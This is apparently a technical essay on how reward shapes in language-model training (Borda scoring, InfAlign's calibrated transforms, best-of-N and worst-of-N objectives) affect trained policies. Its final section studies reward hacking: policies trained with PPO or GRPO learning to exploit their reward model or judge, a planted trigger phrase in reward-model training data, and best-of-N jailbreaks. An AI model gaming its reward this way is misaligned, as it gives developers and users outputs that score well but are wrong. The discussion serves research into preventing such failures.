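Saari (2022), in *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem*, gives an example with 70 voters. Of these, 25 rank the candidates A₁ > A₂ > A₃, 23 rank them A₂ > A₃ > A₁, and 22 rank them A₃ > A₁ > A₂. Under the Borda count, A₁ gets 2 points for each of its 25 first places and 1 point for each of its 22 second places, a total of 72. Adding up A₁'s votes in each pairwise comparison gives the same total, because 47 voters prefer it to A₂ and 25 prefer it to A₃. Saari notes that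 the Borda count is the only positional rule whose result always follows from pairwise votes.

The reciprocal and exponential schemes need more information than pairwise comparisons provide. Suppose half of the judges rank three answers X > Y > Z and the other half rank them Z > Y > X. The judges then split evenly on every pair. The same is true if half rank them Y > X > Z and half Z > X > Y. The reciprocal scheme gives Y the lowest average reward in the first case and X the lowest in the second, even though the pairwise data are identical.

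A system that asks each annotator about a single pair can therefore estimate average linear rewards but not average reciprocal or exponential ones. To estimate those, it would need either complete rankings or each annotator's verdicts on all the pairs in a group, with a record of which verdicts came from the same annotator. If one annotator's verdicts contain no cycles, they form a ranking, and the developer can apply any mapping from ranks to rewards.

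### Reward learning as a Borda count

Most reward models learn from comparisons alone, and the usual way of training them turns out to order answers as the Borda count does. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss. One answer gets a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher average probability of beating the other candidates. Their theorem assumes that:

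- there is a finite set of answers;
- the data are unlimited, and every pair is equally likely to come up for comparison;
- the reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others;
- training includes a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best fit.

The judges' choices don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the judges may disagree with one another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, for the case without the penalty. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one:

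$$\text{Borda}(y)=\text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

Here z is a candidate drawn at random. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a candidate with a higher r(y) always has a higher Borda score.

For the four answers above, the best fit scores B at 0.63, C and D at 0, and A at −0.21. It predicts that A beats B 30% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. The model gets some individual matchups wrong, but it reproduces each answer's average win rate. A developer who used this reward model to rank the answers, then applied the reciprocal scheme, would still give B the highest reward, because the scores don't preserve how often A comes first.

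Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. If some answers appear in comparisons more often, beating them counts for more. A real network also can't set each answer's score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that a reward model that is linear in fixed features of the answers can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. They also note that many developers replace split votes with the majority verdict before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority vote, regardless of the margin.

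Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case of real disagreement, using a dataset in which half of the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They compared reward models trained on each half and on both, measuring how often each model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one for prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The rate was 52% for the helpfulness model, 4% for the harmlessness model and 25% for the model trained on both.

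They then trained models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of that distribution. The better of two versions lowered the rate to 13%, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. This approach penalises answers that divide opinion, whereas a top-heavy mapping tends to reward them. A developer therefore has good reason to avoid the reciprocal scheme when judges disagree and a bad answer could do serious harm.

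### Dependence on the other candidates

A common objection to the Borda count is that a third candidate can reverse the order of two others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer the reverse, so blue wins. If we add green, and the ballots become blue > red > green for the three and red > green > blue for the two, red wins by 7 points to 6, even though no one has changed their mind about red and blue.

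Blue still wins here under Nauru's reciprocal scheme, but extra colours can change that result too. If the two red supporters place three extra colours between red and blue, and everyone else places them last, red wins by 3.5 points to 3.4. Under the Borda count, the difference between two candidates' points on a ballot depends only on how many candidates are ranked between them, while under Nauru's scheme it also depends on how many are ranked above both. This is because the gap in points between first and second place is much larger than the gap between third and fourth.

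This is a practical problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. Green comes directly below red on all five ballots, so it could be a slightly worse copy of red, and adding it makes red win. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives an answer less weight in the Bradley-Terry loss when many similar answers are present, so that adding a near-copy hardly changes the scores. The developer must decide how to measure similarity between answers.

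Defenders of the Borda count reply that the supposedly irrelevant candidates carry information. A voter who places several candidates between red and blue may well have a stronger preference than one who ranks those two next to each other. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) allows the order of two candidates to depend on how many places apart voters put them. It proves that, under further conditions such as symmetry, only the average gap matters, and this gap is the difference between their Borda scores.

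Saari offers a different defense of Borda, arguing that requiring the order of each pair to be independent of other candidates means treating the pairwise votes separately, and that those votes can form cycles even when every voter is consistent. Saari shows that the Borda count removes the cyclic part of the votes and keeps the closest consistent set of scores. Kenneth Arrow's theorem also weakens the objection, because with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet the independence requirement and a few other modest conditions unless it always follows a single voter.

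I find these replies more convincing when the candidates vary than when they are near-copies. The number of paraphrases ranked between two answers depends on how often the policy produced the paraphrased answer, not on how strongly anyone prefers one of the two to the other.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose giving up the single ranking and training the policy towards a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. If one answer beats every rival by majority, as blue does in the colour example and B does among the four answers, the maximal lottery always chooses it. If the majority preferences form a cycle, it spreads probability over several answers. It requires only pairwise comparisons, and adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect it, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can.

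### Strength of preference and honest rankings

Another objection is that evenly spaced points assume equal differences in quality between adjacent ranks. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) uses Borda points to combine language-model judges' rankings of financial advice. It lists this assumption as a weakness because judges may see larger differences near the top. Borda defended even spacing by arguing that if we know only that a voter ranks B between A and C, we have no reason to place B nearer to one than the other. Reilly finds this argument unconvincing but considers Nauru's spacing arbitrary in some ways too.

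Neither Borda nor Dowdall voting measures how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to hear about a grant for poorer students, while a minority would benefit greatly from hearing about it. Comparisons between an answer that mentions the grant and one that doesn't would teach the chatbot to leave it out. With only two answers, every mapping from ranks to rewards gives the same result. Correcting that result would require knowing how strong the preferences are, and rankings don't record this.

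The Borda count is also easy to manipulate. In 1991, Kiribati's parliament used it to choose which of eight politicians could run for president. Reilly reports that two groups of members gave their lower preferences to weak candidates instead of their main rivals, which kept the popular opposition leader off the ballot. Moving a rival from second to last among four candidates lowers that rival's score by 0.67 points under the linear scheme and 0.33 under the reciprocal one. Language-model judges may have no reason to do this, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that human annotators could misreport their preferences to influence a reward model.

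## InfAlign: training for best-of-N selection

An answer's rank depends on the rest of its group as well as on the judge. The same answer can come first in a weak group and fifth in a strong one. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, the policy learns from an answer's average reward over many random groups, and that average depends on the scheme.

The difference is most useful to a developer who plans to deploy the model with best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. This developer needs the best of the N answers to be good and cares less about the typical one.

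### The average reward in a random group

Let q be the probability that an answer beats a random draw from the policy. Assume the judge makes no errors and there are no ties. In a group of K candidates, the answer faces K − 1 independent opponents, and each beats it with probability 1 − q. If B opponents beat it, its rank is 1 + B.

Under the pairwise win rate, the average score is simply q. For the score 1/r, averaging over the binomial distribution of B gives

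$$E\left[\frac{1}{1+B}\right]=\frac{1-q^K}{K(1-q)}=\frac{1+q+\dots+q^{K-1}}{K}$$

In the exponential scheme, each opponent multiplies the score by γ if it wins and by 1 if it loses. That is an average factor of γ + (1 − γ)q per opponent, so the average score is

$$\left(\gamma+(1-\gamma)q\right)^{K-1}$$

The table lists the values for groups of eight with γ = 1/2, and also includes a scheme that rewards the winner with 1 and the others with 0.

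| q | Pairwise win rate | Reciprocal | Exponential | Winner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Min-max normalisation would shift and stretch the reciprocal and exponential columns without changing their shape. An answer that improves from q = 0.9 to q = 0.99 gains 0.09 under the pairwise win rate, 0.25 under the reciprocal scheme and 0.45 if only the winner gets a reward.

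Best-of-n selection keeps an answer if it beats n − 1 random opponents, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. The pairwise reward is therefore an answer's chance of winning a best-of-2. The reciprocal reward is the average of its chances in a best-of-1, a best-of-2 and so on up to a best-of-8. The exponential reward also averages these chances, but weights them as if each of the seven opponents took part with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 1/2, both schemes have a mean of 3.5 opponents, which is why the two columns nearly agree at the top. In a group of 64, the reciprocal scheme has a mean of 31.5 opponents, while the pairwise win rate still has one.

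### From rewards to a policy

How much does the shape of the reward change the policy that training produces? If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The reference model's probability for each answer is multiplied by an exponential of the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

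Only differences between rewards matter here. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by Δ, its odds against the other are multiplied by exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.1 and two answers whose q, measured against the reference model, is 0.9 and 0.99, pairwise rewards multiply the odds of the better answer by 2.5 and reciprocal rewards by about 13.

The two rewards do agree on the single best answer, which gets the largest multiplier under any order-preserving reward. As β shrinks, the optimal policy under any such reward concentrates on that answer. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) trained models on the share of reference answers that an answer matches or beats. They showed that for small enough β, the optimal policy hardly depends on which increasing function they apply to that share. In preliminary experiments, however, the logarithm did slightly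 worse than no transformation, which they attribute to real training rarely reaching the optimum.

The exponential formula assumes a fixed reward for each answer. Ranking within a group breaks this assumption because each answer is compared with others from the same policy, which get better as the policy trains. Suppose an answer starts at q = 0.9, and training then makes a typical answer as good as the best of four used to be. The same answer now beats a random draw with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so its average pairwise reward falls from 0.90 to 0.66 and its reciprocal reward from 0.71 to 0.35. Vojnovic and Yun found that the policies GRPO settles on also rescale the reference probabilities, but not by an exponential factor.

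### Win probabilities against a fixed model

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, avoid the moving target. Their work first appeared in December 2024, and the machine-learning conference ICML published it the following year. They describe a three-step method:

1. Calibrate. For each training prompt, sample 100 answers from the reference model and score them with the reward model. A new answer's calibrated reward u is the share of the 100 that it beats, with half a point for a tie.
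2. Transform. Apply an increasing function Φ to u, chosen to suit the way the model will be used.
3. Train with a KL penalty on the transformed reward.

Step 1 is the pairwise win rate again, except that the opponents stay the same throughout training. It makes the calibrated rewards of the reference model's answers uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, regardless of the prompt or the reward model's scale. The developer can therefore work out a good Φ without training anything.

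The method also covers what Balashankar and colleagues call worst-of-N, where the goal is to make the worst of N answers as safe as possible. This is what a defender wants against a best-of-N jailbreak, in which an attacker samples many answers to a harmful request and uses the most harmful one.

They prove that for any such procedure, some transformed reward makes ordinary KL-regularised training arrive at the best policy. This is less surprising than it sounds, because one can take the best policy and solve the exponential formula for the reward. The difficulty is finding the reward without already knowing the policy. For best-of-N, where the goal is that the trained model's best of N beats the reference model's best of N, the optimal transformation satisfies

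$$\Phi(u)=-N^2\int_u^1 \bigl(t\,F(t)\bigr)^{N-1}dt$$

Here F(t) is the share of the trained policy's answers with a calibrated reward below t. F depends on Φ through the exponential formula, so InfAlign alternates between the two equations until Φ and F stop changing.

With N = 1, the formula gives u − 1, which is the linear scheme. With N = 4 and a policy that training has not yet changed, F(t) = t and the formula gives a constant plus a multiple of u⁷. The seventh power arises because an answer changes the result of a best-of-4 contest only if it beats all four of the other side's answers and none of the other three on its own side does. The probability of this is proportional to u⁷.

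A winner-only reward in a group of eight has the same average, q⁷, so at the start of training, rewarding only the winner is in expectation exactly right for best-of-4. But this estimate of q⁷ is noisy because seven of the eight rollouts earn the same reward, and the theory of evolution strategies shows how much such noise can slow training. Calibrating against 100 stored answers gives a finer estimate of u before applying the steep function.

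### What each shape gains and loses

The table applies the win-rate formulas in *InfAlign* to four reward shapes. β differs between rows so that every policy has the same KL divergence from the reference model, 0.61. With equal β, the policies would differ in how far they moved from the reference model as well as in reward shape. For comparison, always choosing the best of four answers from the reference model would produce a divergence of 0.64. The reciprocal row uses the average reward against seven random answers from the reference model.

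| Reward as a function of u | Ordinary win rate | Best-of-4 win rate | Worst-of-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 79% | 79% | 95% |
| Linear | 80% | 82% | 92% |
| Reciprocal | 78% | 87% | 81% |
| exp(10u) | 73% | 89% | 70% |

The first three shapes are nearly equal on the ordinary win rate, which compares one answer from each model, so testing only single answers could miss the effect of the mapping. Under best-of-4 selection, the reciprocal scheme beats the linear one by about five points, but it loses by eleven when the worst answer counts.

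The curves that Balashankar and colleagues computed fit this pattern. Linear and logarithmic rewards are optimal or nearly optimal for the ordinary win rate but fall short for best-of-4, where exp(10u) comes close to the derived optimum. For worst-of-4, −exp(−10u), which is steep at the bottom instead of the top, is also nearly optimal. A smaller exponent of 5 works well for best-of-2 and worst-of-2.

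These figures are for policies that follow the exponential formula exactly and a judge that never errs, so they are best read as an upper limit on what changing the shape could achieve at this amount of drift.

### Experiments with PaLM-2

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, and also built the reward models from it. The data were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations and a set of Reddit posts to summarise. The training algorithm was PPO. They used a larger model, PaLM-2 M, to judge the results, and its judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time.

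With exp(10u), the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation. On harmlessness, the negative exponential raised the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5%. Tests with other values of N supported the theoretical calculations, since exp(5u) did better for best-of-2 and exp(10u) for best-of-4. Both also beat the competing methods at N = 32, so a developer who guesses N wrongly can still get some of the benefit.

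The gains are about as large as the idealised table suggests, but they don't isolate the effect of the transformation. The competing methods, such as IPO and BOND, differ from InfAlign in training as well as in reward shape. Calibration alone, with the linear reward, already beat them on the ordinary win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness. The "up to" figures also come from the most favourable of many settings. The fairest measure of what the shape contributes would be the gap between the calibrated linear and exponential rewards under the same PPO set-up.

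Results against GRPO were similar. The linear version of InfAlign matched GRPO on the ordinary win rate, and InfAlign did better at best-of-4. The GRPO run was unusual because it used groups of 100 and drew all its rollouts from a fixed model, so the comparison is weak evidence about GRPO as developers normally run it.

### Later work on training for several attempts

Later work has made the need for such methods clearer. Training on verifier rewards can make best-of-N selection worse when N is large, a problem that *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) aims to fix. The training shifts the policy towards answers it already gives often, so the unusual answers that selection with a large N relies on become rarer.

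Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) came closer to this report's question in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* by changing the shape of the reward under standard GRPO. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code, scoring each attempt by the share of tests it passed. As in InfAlign, they converted each score into a win probability u against stored reference answers. They then applied a function derived for the best of k attempts, which is close to uᵏ when the KL penalty is strong, and standardised the results as usual in GRPO. Standardisation removes differences in scale, so only the shape of the reward varied between k = 1, 2 and 4.

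On difficult programming problems, k = 1 typically gave the largest improvement for a single attempt. Its lead over the untrained model shrank as the number of attempts grew, until the untrained model caught up. The policies trained with k = 2 and k = 4 did slightly worse than the k = 1 policy on a single attempt but better with many. The same trade-off appeared with a second training algorithm, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The derivation assumes no ties, but programs often tie by passing the same share of tests.

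With pass-or-fail rewards there is no shape to choose, and the adjustment has to work between prompts instead. Matrenok and colleagues proved that training for at least one success in k attempts is equivalent to ordinary training with the reward for a pass multiplied by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

where p is the success rate of the optimal policy on that prompt. For k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 on a prompt with a success rate of 10% and 0.004 on one with a success rate of 90%. GRPO's standardisation would cancel a multiplier that is the same for every rollout in a group. Their experiments with pass-or-fail rewards applied it through two other algorithms.

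Training for one particular N isn't always the best way to do well at that N. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method, which combines the objectives for all numbers of attempts, with training directly for a success within 16 attempts. On a maze task, the combined method solved 92.2% of problems within 16 attempts, while the direct method solved 76.7%. The combined method also did better on single attempts, solving 84.4% against 74.5%. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to numerical rewards by adding up the best-of-k objectives for every k, each with weight 1/k. The reciprocal scheme's even mixture of best-of-1 to best-of-K is somewhat similar, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

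### Errors at the top of the ranking

A reward given mostly for ranking among the very best answers depends on the judge recognising those answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a reward model that placed a long, methodical answer to a mathematics problem at the 99.8th percentile of all the answers it scored, although the result was wrong and the format did not follow the instructions.

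Suppose such an answer belongs at the median. With the settings used for the table of win rates, the linear reward would multiply its odds against a correctly judged median answer by 11, the reciprocal reward by 20, and exp(10u) by 27. For the same overall drift, the two steeper schemes would therefore raise the misjudged answer's odds two or three times as much as the linear reward.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analysed where a judge's errors do most harm. They assume that the judge's scores have the same distribution as true quality but may go to the wrong answers. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and an error at level u affects the win rate in proportion to exp(u/β). If the judge reverses the order of the best tenth of answers, the win rate falls, by their formula, from 90% to 89% at β = 0.1 and from 99% to 91% at β = 0.01. Reversing the worst tenth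 has no noticeable effect in either case. Even the linear reward is therefore sensitive to errors among the best answers when the penalty is weak, because the exponential in the optimal policy gives those answers the most weight.

They also measured how accurate a judge is in that region. The judge scored answers against a checklist that a language model had written for each prompt. It agreed with a stronger judge on 66% of pairs of answers from a weaker model, but on only 40% of pairs from a better model. Agreement fell below 50% because ties counted as errors, and a checklist often can't separate two good answers. Rewriting the checklists to distinguish between excellent answers raised agreement on the better model's pairs to between 46% and 49%. Policies trained with GRPO on the improved checklists won more often (39.7% instead of 31.3% on general prompts), and in longer runs they started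 exploiting the judge later.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion to InfAlign's about the best reward shape. They argue that high scores are the least trustworthy, so the reward should level off towards an upper limit. Their reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that an answer beats a reference answer. After one epoch of PPO with raw scores, a 2-billion-parameter model had learned to exploit the reward model, and its length-adjusted win rate against its starting point was 0.1%. With the flattened reward, the win rate was 70.8%.

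This is strong evidence against raw scores under PPO, but weaker evidence against a steep mapping from ranks, because every rank-based reward already has an upper limit. The flattened reward, averaged over several reference answers, is also a soft version of the pairwise win rate, so it is roughly linear in rank. Min-max normalisation, which doesn't flatten the top, reached 67.0%, so flattening may have contributed little. Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect under GRPO, which fits their view that much of the benefit comes from stabilising the second network that PPO needs and GRPO lacks.

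Balashankar and colleagues suggest that calibration itself protects against reward hacking. They added a fixed phrase, such as "Sure", to the preferred answers in the reward model's training data, then tested the model on pairs with the phrase on the worse answer. The calibrated models were more accurate than the uncalibrated ones. This is puzzling because they also prove that calibration preserves the order of any two answers to the same prompt, and accuracy depends only on that order. The improvement presumably came from some other difference between the models.

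Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that best-of-N selection is itself open to reward hacking, even when success means winning comparisons, and they propose a variant that provably avoids this. If a developer trains with a steep reward and then selects answers with the same judge, that judge's mistakes can affect the result in both training and selection. Using a different judge for selection would help, as long as the two don't share the same weaknesses.
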